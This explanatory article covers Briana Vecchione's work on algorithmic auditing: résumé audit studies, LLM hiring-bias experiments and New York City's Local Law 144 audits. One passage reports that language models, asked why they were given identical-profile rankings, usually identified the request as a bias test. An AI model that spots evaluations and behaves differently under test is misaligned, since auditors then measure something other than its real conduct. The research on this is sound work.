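# Briana Vecchione on algorithmic auditing and AI accountability

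## Who is Briana Vecchione, and what did her 2021 paper say about auditing algorithms?

Briana Vecchione is a technical researcher at Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York that studies the social effects of data and automation. Much of her work examines whether auditing algorithms makes the companies that build and use them accountable for harm. She has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Pace University and a doctorate in information science from Cornell University, where Solon Barocas and Karen Levy advised her, according to a 2020 Facebook Research fellowship page. While at Cornell, she worked with Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues on *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposes that every dataset come with a document recording why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses they recommend. Her funders have included Google,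 Meta, Microsoft, the National Science Foundation, and the MacArthur and Mozilla foundations.

Her later joint work covers New York City's law on automated hiring tools, the software auditors use, and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. She now mainly studies people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. In *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (2025), she reported on a first round of interviews. Some people had used a chatbot during a panic attack at two in the morning, some could not afford a therapist or did not trust one, and many wanted to say things they were ashamed to tell another person. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* applies this research to state law.

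### What counts as an audit

An algorithmic audit is an assessment of an algorithmic system against stated expectations, meant to help hold someone responsible for it. This definition condenses one by Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) in *AI auditing*, a survey that Vecchione co-wrote. Auditors must be separate from the people who engineered the system, though they may work for the same company. They must examine a specific system, so a study of a hypothetical model that the researchers trained themselves does not count. The assessment must also bear on some judgment about the technology, so Birhane and colleagues exclude many academic papers about fairness in the abstract.

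An audit may come from the developer's own staff, from a contractor or from outsiders such as journalists, academics and advocacy groups. Writers often call these first-, second- and third-party audits, but they disagree on the numbering. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a third-party auditor has no contract with the developer, and a consulting firm that the developer hires is a second party. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) records a different convention, in which a nominally independent firm hired to do the audit is the third party, and investigations by journalists and academics are not conventionally considered audits. A law that calls for a "third-party audit" could therefore mean one by a consultant the audited company pays or by someone it has never paid. Birhane and colleagues classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the company. Auditors who have one are usually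 chosen and paid by the company they examine. Those without one pick their own targets, struggle to get the information they need, and risk retaliation when they publish.

### From community surveys to fictitious résumés

By 2021 people were calling almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, contrast this loose usage with an older, narrower one from the social sciences. There, an audit study is a field experiment that measures discrimination by sending matched testers or applications to real decision makers. They review the history of that method to see what auditors of algorithms could learn from it, and acknowledge that they rely heavily on an overview by Frances Cherry and Marc Bendick.

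The history begins with activists in the 1940s and 1950s. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights in the United States, so civic groups had to rely on persuasion, and for that they needed facts about how much discrimination there was. Residents organized "community self-surveys", collecting data through interviews with training and support from researchers. Some groups later met with the organizations they had audited to discuss the results. According to a manual from the period, people find knowledge more authentic when they have gathered it themselves, and are more likely to act on it. In the 1970s, the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person audits, which community groups and local researchers carried out together. These audits showed that discrimination against Black renters and homebuyers was common across the country, and they influenced federal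 policy.

Such partnerships later became rarer because they took a lot of work and did little for an academic career, and because social scientists were coming to expect more rigorous statistics. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) also describes technical weaknesses of in-person testing. Two testers matched for height, dress and manner still differ in many ways. Testers know the purpose of the study and may unintentionally act in ways that confirm what they expect. The cost also keeps samples small. Bertrand and Mullainathan instead ran a correspondence study, an audit study done on paper or online with fictitious applicants.

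Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They chose distinctive first names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those that people surveyed in Chicago did not associate with the expected race. They typically sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, they randomly assigned one résumé a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points and a ratio of 1.50. Better credentials raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-sounding names, an increase small enough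 to be due to chance.

The original study found that White names drew 50% more callbacks than Black names (9.65% against 6.45%), which means that Black names drew about a third fewer. Vecchione and colleagues misstate this result, writing that Black applicants were about 50% less likely than White applicants to get a callback. Their argument does not depend on the error, but anyone who takes the figure from their paper will overstate the gap. The gap persisted in a later experiment in Boston and Philadelphia. *Do black lives matter to employers?* reports that, before the killing of George Floyd in 2020, 24.5% of White applicants and 17.9% of similar Black applicants in that experiment heard back, a ratio of 1.37.

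### Four lessons for auditing algorithms

An audit study measures a single moment of decision. A résumé experiment covers the choice of whom to interview but not the interview itself, and it misses jobs that people get through friends. Vecchione and colleagues call this a "thin slice" view of discrimination. Their main evidence is that only 13 of more than 100 hiring experiments followed applicants as far as a job offer, a count that also appears in *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2018). Quillian and colleagues analyzed 12 of the 13. The published version, *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination after the Callback*, reports that majority applicants received 53% more callbacks than comparable minority applicants and 145% more job offers. Among applicants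 who reached the interview stage, employers therefore made offers to majority applicants at about 1.6 times the rate for minority applicants (2.45 divided by 1.53).

Vecchione and colleagues conclude that audits of résumé screening "necessarily underestimate" discrimination in hiring. "Usually" would be safer than "necessarily", because an employer could in principle favor minority candidates at the interview. Discrimination after the callback also correlated only weakly with discrimination before it (r = 0.21), so a gap in callbacks is a poor predictor of discrimination later in hiring.

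With algorithms, the equivalent mistake is to test the software and ignore how people use it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not set the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work, and the ACLU replied that it had used the product's default of 80%. Vecchione and colleagues think audits are most meaningful under actual conditions of use, and they want more "end-to-end" audits that include the people and institutions around the software. They point to research showing that judges follow the recommendations of risk-scoring tools inconsistently and may bring back a bias that the tool's designers had removed. Such audits are difficult for outsiders, who can buy a face recognition service but cannot easily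 watch a police department use it.

Another lesson concerns experimental control and depends on the legal distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is a decision that takes a protected trait such as race or gender into account, while disparate impact is unequal outcomes between groups, whether or not the decision used a protected trait. Résumé experiments detect disparate treatment because the applications differ systematically only in the name, so if employers respond to them differently, the name is the cause. But many algorithms in fields like hiring do not take race or gender as an input, so most auditors who look for discrimination in them measure disparate impact. They run many people's records through the system and compare the results by group, which lacks the control that made the résumé experiments convincing. If fewer women pass, the company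 can say that the women in the sample had less relevant experience, and the comparison alone cannot refute this. Some auditors instead compare error rates between groups, because they believe people are owed equally accurate assessments even where they are not owed equal outcomes.

Vecchione and colleagues also cite a criticism of tight experimental control. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that a researcher can't change a person's gender or race while leaving everything else about them in place. Being a woman, or being Black, shapes many details of someone's life and how others treat them, so an experimenter who holds those details equal removes part of what gender or race is from the comparison. This is a good reason not to read a callback gap as the whole effect of race on a person's chances. It doesn't undermine the narrower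 result that Bertrand and Mullainathan claim, since they note that, strictly, their effects concern how racially distinctive a name sounds.

Without controls, an audit's result depends on whose data the auditor used. For example, a tool that marks applicants down for gaps in employment will pass men and women at equal rates in a test sample where both have equally many gaps, but will pass women at a lower rate if more of the women who really apply have taken time out to raise children. The consulting firm O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing examined an automated assessment sold by HireVue, a maker of hiring software, and reported no bias, but gave no details of the dataset behind that finding. Vecchione and colleagues suggest that the omission may be a habit left over from résumé experiments, where readers can infer the data because only race or gender varies. Commercial confidentiality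 would explain it just as well. Either way, readers of the firm's report cannot judge whether the result would hold for the people HireVue's customers assess.

The paper also distinguishes evidence about a market from evidence against a named institution. In an unpaired study, researchers send different applicants to different employers and compare the totals. This can be statistically more powerful and arouses less suspicion, but it proves discrimination without identifying an employer to hold responsible, which Cherry and Bendick called "villainy without villains." In a paired study, each employer gets applications from both groups, though even then a few résumés prove little about any one firm. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, employers favored White applicants in 111 advertisements and Black applicants in 46, but the data can't show which employers would have done the same a second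 time.

Auditors of algorithms are better placed here because their target is usually one identifiable system, and they can repeat a test thousands of times if they can query it freely. But they may lack personal accounts like those of in-person testers, who could describe how a landlord had treated them. Vecchione and colleagues think such accounts help to bring about reform. They praise the news organization ProPublica for pairing its statistics on COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, with the experiences of people the tool had scored.

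Their last consideration is partnership with the communities that discrimination affects. Volunteers can use European data protection law to obtain their own records and donate them to researchers, and companies can pay users who report bias, as some already pay people who find security flaws. Some audits begin without an organizer. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they had access to the same assets. Many others, including Steve Wozniak, reported similar cases. New York's financial regulator investigated and eventually found no wrongdoing. In 2020 a student posted pictures on Twitter to show that Zoom had erased a Black colleague's head, and noticed that Twitter's automatic previews kept cropping the pictures to show only white faces. Other users tried their own pictures, with similar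 results. Twitter had already run an internal bias audit of the cropping system, but after these posts it announced that it would revisit the algorithm and give users more control over previews.

Vecchione and colleagues present both episodes as examples of the same tradeoff, in which the public gains awareness and a voice but the audit loses some rigor. They do not discuss whether outsiders could repeat the tests. Anyone could upload a picture to Twitter and look at the crop, so users were in effect replicating one another's test, whereas cardholders could not see how the lender had set a limit, or apply again as the other spouse with everything else unchanged. Informal audits seem to be much more useful when strangers can repeat them.

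### Where rigor and participation conflict

In one respect, the conflict between rigor and participation seems unavoidable. The organizers of the self-surveys valued participants' sense of urgency, but Bertrand and Mullainathan see testers who know and care what a study is for as a source of error. Researchers cannot recruit people because they care about discrimination and also keep them from knowing that it is the subject. Volunteers also select themselves, so their reports cannot show how common a problem is.

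Elsewhere the obstacle is largely money. The housing audits of the 1970s covered the whole country and still involved community groups, but they had a federal department as sponsor. Researchers also don't need a random sample to choose which system to examine, or for which harm. Vecchione and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers use users' reports to decide where to look, then test those places systematically. They do not say who should prevail when users are convinced and the systematic test finds nothing. They also offer no evidence that audits with community partners lead to more reform than audits without them. The influence of the housing audits does not settle this, because those audits had federal backing. Vecchione and colleagues end the paper with questions, including how broadly to define discrimination and what kinds of evidence would support affected groups, and concede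 that the answers are not straightforward.

### Résumé experiments on language models

Reuters had reported that a recruiting tool Amazon abandoned penalized résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In a footnote to their 2021 paper, Vecchione and her colleagues wrote that they knew of no audit that had tested for such penalties experimentally, by varying the signals of gender or race given to an algorithm and holding everything else constant. Researchers have since run such tests, which are easy to do with large language models because the models read résumés as text.

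Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran it on 14 models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, identical within a pair except for a distinctively White or Black name. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. None of the 13 models released since then significantly favored White names. Seven significantly favored Black names, even after correction for the number of models tested, and the largest gap was 3.01 points, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with results favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

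Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across generations of models, but only one model represents the older generation. They also note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap a large field experiment found among Fortune 500 employers. That comparison can mislead because GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates. In relative terms, White names got only about 2% more callbacks than Black names, compared with 50% more in the newspaper experiment. But Black names got about a quarter more rejections, so the gap looks worse by that measure.

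In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the interval included zero.

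They also found a problem with the method. When they had a model rank one profile under four names, one for each racial group, the result was always a tie. The same happened when the four versions differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. Ties were partly to be expected, since the instructions allowed them and the text was otherwise identical. But when the researchers asked the models what such a request had been for, 89% of the answers were that it was a fairness or bias test. That fell to 2% when the candidates' qualifications varied too. Varying the qualifications disguises the test and makes it more like the one Bertrand and Mullainathan ran in 2001, when they sent each employer résumés that differed in content and layout and relied on chance to even out the differences. Even in the disguised rankings, list order mattered about as much as any demographic signal, with candidates gaining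 0.11 places from being named first.

Both experiments measure disparate treatment, and only through names. Neither examined a hiring product in use, with an employer's own instructions and a recruiter who acts on the output. A model that treats identical résumés identically could still reject more Black applicants than White ones if it favors schools, employers or unbroken careers that are less common among Black applicants. To detect this, an auditor needs the results for real applicants, which New York City sought when it made bias audits of hiring tools mandatory in 2023.

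## What did researchers find when New York City required audits of hiring tools?

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city council passed it in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. That fall, Vecchione and colleagues from Cornell, Data & Society and Consumer Reports searched for the audits. Of the 391 employers they examined, 18 had published one. They could not tell how many of the other 373 had broken the law.

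### What employers must do

The duties fall on whoever uses the software to hire. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies to screen applicants, or employees up for promotion, with an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Most employers rent these tools from vendors, but *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the vendor is not responsible for the audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the study Vecchione co-wrote, explains that the city has authority over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere.

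The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP)'s *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) gives details of the audit. An independent auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, cannot work for the employer or the vendor, and cannot have a financial interest in either. Employers still choose the auditor, and the DCWP keeps no list of approved ones. A vendor may also commission an audit for its customers to rely on.

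The auditor must normally use records of real applicants, and may pool them from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on pooled records only if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. Pooling helps when each employer has few applicants, but it can hide a problem at one of them. If a tool favors men at one company and women at another, both may be able to publish a pooled figure that looks balanced.

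Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days in advance and name the qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess. The employer can give this notice on its website, in the job posting, or by mail or email. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one, so an applicant who objects to the software may have to look for work elsewhere.

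A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so an employer that skipped many notices could in principle owe more.

Enforcement depends on complaints because, according to Wright and colleagues, the law gives the DCWP no power to look for violations itself. They knew of no complaints when they published. The DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who never got a notice from the employer is unlikely to know either. Local Law 144 gives applicants no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights under discrimination law intact.

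### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

The audits measure disparate impact with the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a résumé-screening tool advances 100 of the men (50%) and 70 of the women (35%). The impact ratio for women is 0.35 divided by 0.50, or 0.70. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

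The employer in this example must publish the 0.70 ratio but may keep using the tool. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the DCWP confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the audit's result. Other laws against discrimination still apply. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. To meet that standard, the tool would have had to advance 80 women instead of 70. An employer with a lower ratio can try to show that its selection criteria are relevant to the job, and one with a higher ratio can still lose a lawsuit.

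The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has moved to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the agency projected final action in November. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. New York's audits would still have to include impact ratios, because the city's own rules define them.

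Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can miss a disparity at the top of the ranking. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers and 80 of them are men, women reach the interview at a quarter of the men's rate. The published impact ratio would still be 1.0, and the audit would comply with the rules.

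### Which tools the law covers

Local Law 144 applies only to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The DCWP's rules give this phrase a narrow meaning. An employer's use of a tool qualifies if any of the following is true:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

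The law also does not apply when an employer uses software to search a résumé bank or invite people to apply, because those people are not yet applicants.

Two employers can therefore use the same product and only one of them need an audit. Suppose both rent the same résumé scorer. The first gives the score half the weight in its decisions and splits the rest equally between a work sample and a phone call, so it needs an audit. The second gives each of the three a third of the weight. Because the score then counts for no more than the other two, this employer needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule other conclusions. Only applicants to the first employer are entitled to a notice and a published audit.

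Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and Wright and colleagues note that the law offers no formal way to challenge their decision. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a plain-language account of the study, adds that a hiring manager might give the score the most weight even though company policy weights other factors equally, and that it is unclear how anyone outside the company would find out.

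### The search for audits

Wright and colleagues wanted to see what a diligent job seeker could find. They started with 568 employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, then added 100 top-ranked internship providers and the employers they had identified in a pilot study. They removed companies far from New York and randomly selected 391 of the remaining 511.

Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 Cornell students searched these employers' websites and their profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students had an hour of training and earned extra course credit. They recorded anything that might be relevant, and the researchers then removed documents that were not audits or notices under the law. Consumer Reports sent employers two rounds of emails asking about anything the search had missed.

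| Employers | Number | With audit report | With notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in New York City | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Seven had an audit report but no notice, and two had a notice but no report. Wright and colleagues think this suggests incomplete compliance. The evidence is weak for the seven, because employers may email their notices to applicants, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen those emails. The two with no report are harder to explain, because an employer that announces its use of an AEDT should also have an audit summary on its website or a link to one. The students may have overlooked it, since the emails to employers turned up two audit reports that the search had missed.

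Of the 26 employers that completed the email survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers had sent 387 follow-up emails, so the respondents are a small, self-selected group. One company replied that it used AEDTs elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law. Someone searching its website would not be able to distinguish it from a company that was ignoring the law.

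The sample also limits how far the 5% figure generalizes. Employers that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs, and hiring software may be more or less common, or more or less openly disclosed, in other kinds of work. The pilot study probably pushed the rate up. If all 14 employers whose audits it found were on the list of 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them on average. Employers already known to publish audits might then account for more than half of the 18. Some would have been on the list anyway because they hire Cornell graduates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

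### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which the public cannot treat a missing audit as a breach, because outsiders cannot tell whether the law applied. The results therefore do not show that 5% of employers obeyed the law and 95% broke it. The term describes what the public can know, not a third option for employers between obeying the law and breaking it.

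The study lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website. These reasons have very different legal consequences, which are listed in the right-hand column and inferred from the city's rules.

| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an AEDT. | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law. | Yes, if it has no current audit or has not published it |
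| It has decided that its tool is outside the law's scope. | Only if that decision is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking or waiting for an auditor. | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has commissioned an audit but withholds the results to limit its legal risk. | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It has commissioned an audit and notifies applicants by mail or email. | Not by sending notices this way, but the audit summary must still be online |
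| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find. | Possibly, because the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

The true compliance rate is the share of covered employers that published an audit, but nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covers. If it covered 20 of the 391 employers, 18 published audits could mean 90% compliance, whereas if it covered 200, the same 18 would mean 9%. A survey of how many employers use hiring software would not be enough to find the rate, because coverage also depends on how much weight each employer gives the software's output.

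The number of audits is also an imperfect measure, because some employers may publish one when they do not have to. One employer in the study posted an audit but argued, in a long disclaimer above it, that its tool was not an AEDT under the law. Companies may do this out of caution while the scope of a new law is unclear, or in the hope of improving their reputation.

Null compliance arises partly because researchers and job seekers cannot demand a company's internal hiring criteria. A regulator with the power to inspect those criteria could establish whether the law applied, but under Local Law 144 as Wright and colleagues describe it, the DCWP had little more access than the students did.

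### What the published audits contained

Some employers posted the same report as others using the same vendor, so the 18 audits came to 13 distinct reports. These contained 386 impact ratios, of which nine, or about 2%, were below 0.8. That percentage is not an estimate of how often hiring tools fail the four-fifths rule. The most favored group in each comparison has a ratio of 1.0 by definition, so if the 386 include those ratios, many of them could never have fallen below 0.8.

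A bigger problem is that employers chose what to publish. Wright and colleagues doubt that almost none of the employers in their sample used a tool with ratios below 0.8, and auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had withheld their audit results. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down its audit before their search began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not reply when they contacted it. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, though the rules require employers to keep the audit summary online for six months after they last use it.

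The reports also omitted 20% of impact ratios under a DCWP rule that lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups. The reliability of a selection rate depends on the number of people in the group. In a sample of 1,000 applicants, a group just under the limit has 19 members, and a decision about one of them changes the group's rate by about five percentage points. In a pool of 100,000, a group of 1,900 also falls below the limit but is large enough for a fairly precise estimate, so a minimum number of people would be a better test than a minimum percentage.

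The rules require the summary to include the number of applicants and the selection or scoring rate for an excluded group, so a reader who knows the formula could calculate the missing ratio. One report, by the auditing firm Holistic AI for the property company Lendlease, gave no impact ratios for race and ethnicity.

### What job seekers could learn

The law relies on job seekers to use the information. If applicants avoid employers with biased tools, employers have a reason to choose fairer tools. The students' experience suggests that few applicants would manage to do this, and that finding holds even without knowing which employers the law covers.

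Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, and often found neither within 30 minutes. Employers that published these documents put them in website footers, career FAQs, drop-down menus or downloadable PDFs, often among privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits. Only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. In some apparent notices, employers said that they did not use AEDTs, or did not rely on them alone. The second statement does not exempt an employer, because the law can cover a tool that is only one of several factors.

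The audit reports were mostly tables of rates and ratios with little explanation. The law does not require employers to explain even that a lower ratio means a larger disparity. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Only three notices mentioned what types of data the employer collected and used.

Applicants also need to know how people would have judged the same applications, which even clearer reports would leave out. No law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters. The callback gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment gives an impact ratio of 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The experiment shows that human screening can produce large disparities, though a test with matched résumés is not directly comparable with an audit of real applicants. A Black applicant who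 sees a published ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether asking for a human reviewer would improve her chances.

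## Why did so few audits appear, and what has changed since?

Wright and colleagues could see only what employers had posted. In *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study that Vecchione also co-wrote, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues asked auditors what happens before anything is posted. They sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, consultants and lawyers, between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the spirit of the law but did not think it worked well.

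The evidence about employers comes mainly from people they had hired, and a company that decided it needed no audit may never have spoken to an auditor. The interviewees also stood to gain business from a law that covered more tools. They saw firsthand how the audits worked, so their accounts are more useful on that subject than on how many employers avoided audits.

### How the definition narrowed

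Several interviewees blamed the test of whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision, because it lets employers conclude they are exempt. Those who knew how the law was drafted said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Groves and colleagues checked this against the 46 public comments on the final round of rulemaking in January 2023. Vendors asked for narrower definitions, more exceptions and more control over the audits, and one hiring platform wanted an internal team to replace the independent auditor. Civil society groups, including some of the researchers themselves, often asked the DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" test, but industry wanted to keep it and it remained in the rules.

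The comments show that industry got what it asked for, but not that lobbying was the cause. The phrase was already in the statute, which an agency cannot amend, but the DCWP chose to interpret it narrowly.

The definition covers tools in which software calculates how much weight to give each piece of information about an applicant. According to Groves and colleagues, it also excludes tools whose weights a person sets by hand, even if the person does so to discriminate.

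Auditors therefore had to persuade clients that they needed an audit, which one auditor called the "first hurdle". An employer that decided it was exempt saved the auditor's fee and avoided publishing anything. Groves and colleagues go further, citing the 19 audits they found as evidence of "extremely low compliance". But five of those came from vendors, which had no duty to publish, and a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The interviews make it plausible that employers avoided audits, but they don't show how common this was.

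### Data that auditors could not get or trust

Employers are responsible for getting an audit, but the vendor often holds the records the auditor needs. Auditors said that some vendors refused to release data they considered proprietary or sensitive, and that nondisclosure agreements blocked access. One said that vendors were among the biggest obstacles to compliance and that getting the data had required an aggressive stance.

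Some clients had never recorded their applicants' race or sex, and a few argued that their tools therefore could not be biased. The city's rules forbid auditors to guess missing data, but interviewees said it still happened, often by inferring race and gender from names. Wrong guesses put people in the wrong groups, which tends to move the impact ratio toward 1.0 and hide a disparity. One client with no gender data assumed an even split because about half the national population is female. If an auditor applied that assumption to both the applicants and those the tool selected, the ratio would be exactly 1.0 even if the tool favored one gender.

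Even when records are complete, auditors can manipulate the results, because the DCWP gave little guidance on which records to use. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but that their own firm would never do so. A less deliberate bias may be more common. Another interviewee described clients who were "frugal" with data at first but gave full access once the early results showed a problem. If employers supply more data only after a bad result, auditors will recheck only the unlucky samples, and published ratios will look better than they should even if nobody lies.

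Partway through, the DCWP also began requiring auditors to assess scoring tools against the median score instead of the average, which caused delays and extra work.

### Who counts as an auditor

Groves and colleagues found four kinds of work under the name of auditing:

- preparing a company's data and procedures for an audit
- conducting the audit and writing the report
- advising the company on how to reduce any bias
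- certifying that someone else conducted an audit properly

Some interviewees did more than one of these, and they disagreed about whether an auditor should. Two compared the law unfavorably with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars the auditors of public companies' accounts from selling those clients certain other services. Others thought keeping clients at a distance made audits worse. One said that working closely with clients had improved the clients' record-keeping, which made a better audit possible. Two firms avoided the conflict by refusing to call themselves auditors. They also found that general advice on responsible AI paid better than audits.

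Both sides have a point, since an auditor who helps fix a tool learns more about it but then evaluates their own work. Separate firms could do the two jobs, at a higher cost to the employer. Some employers even conducted early audits in-house, on the theory that another department counted as independent, although the DCWP's final rules bar auditors who work for the employer.

### The incentive to withhold an audit

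Auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it, and the law gives employers a reason to do this. An employer that publishes a poor ratio is allowed to keep using the tool, but publication brings no legal protection and gives applicants and their lawyers a statistic to use in a discrimination suit.

An employer that keeps using the tool without publishing the audit risks a fine instead. In theory the fines can reach $547,500 a year, which would deter many employers if they expected to pay it, but an employer that sees a one-in-a-hundred chance of a full year's fines faces an expected cost of only $5,475. A lawsuit is also uncertain, but defending even a weak one can easily cost more than that. One interviewee said it was unclear whether the fine applies per candidate, which would make it far larger.

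The employer can also lawfully avoid the duty to publish by no longer using the tool, or by giving its score less weight so that the law no longer applies. The second option would leave part of the disparity in place.

An employer's risk from lawsuits depends partly on federal policy, which has changed sharply. Federal agencies including the EEOC declared in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing law applied to automated systems as it did to other practices. In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact liability. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional.

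The opinion would make impact ratios much less useful as evidence. Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office argued liability should reach only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The office would also presume that selection procedures are related to the job, and require plaintiffs to show that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity. A ratio of 0.70 would not be enough to show that likelihood, rebut the presumption or prove causation.

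Two law professors, Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, argue that the opinion mischaracterizes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, and Congress has not repealed the disparate impact provisions. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, maintains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that those provisions still cover AI hiring tools.

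Private suits therefore remain possible, and they probably always mattered more to a typical employer than EEOC suits. The law firm Littler (2026) counted only about 97 EEOC suits on substantive issues of all kinds nationwide in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known private case over hiring software, the plaintiffs claim that a dominant supplier's AI tools discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants. The Baltimore Sun's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) noted that the case could have far-reaching consequences. New York's audits would be of limited use in such a case because they cover race and sex but not age or disability. But because the defendant is a vendor, vendors too have reason to worry about what an audit of their data might reveal.

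Employers thus still have a reason to withhold audits, though the legal threat now comes mainly from private plaintiffs and much less from the federal government. Federal policy may also have weakened the incentive to fix a tool. The Office of Legal Counsel objected that the EEOC's guidelines push employers toward race-based decisions, so an employer that adjusts a tool to raise one racial group's ratio might worry about being accused of disparate treatment.

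A plaintiff could obtain even an unpublished audit, since courts can order companies to hand over documents. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, suggests that employers consider having outside counsel conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits. Legal privilege can keep such a review confidential even in a lawsuit.

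### The case for the law

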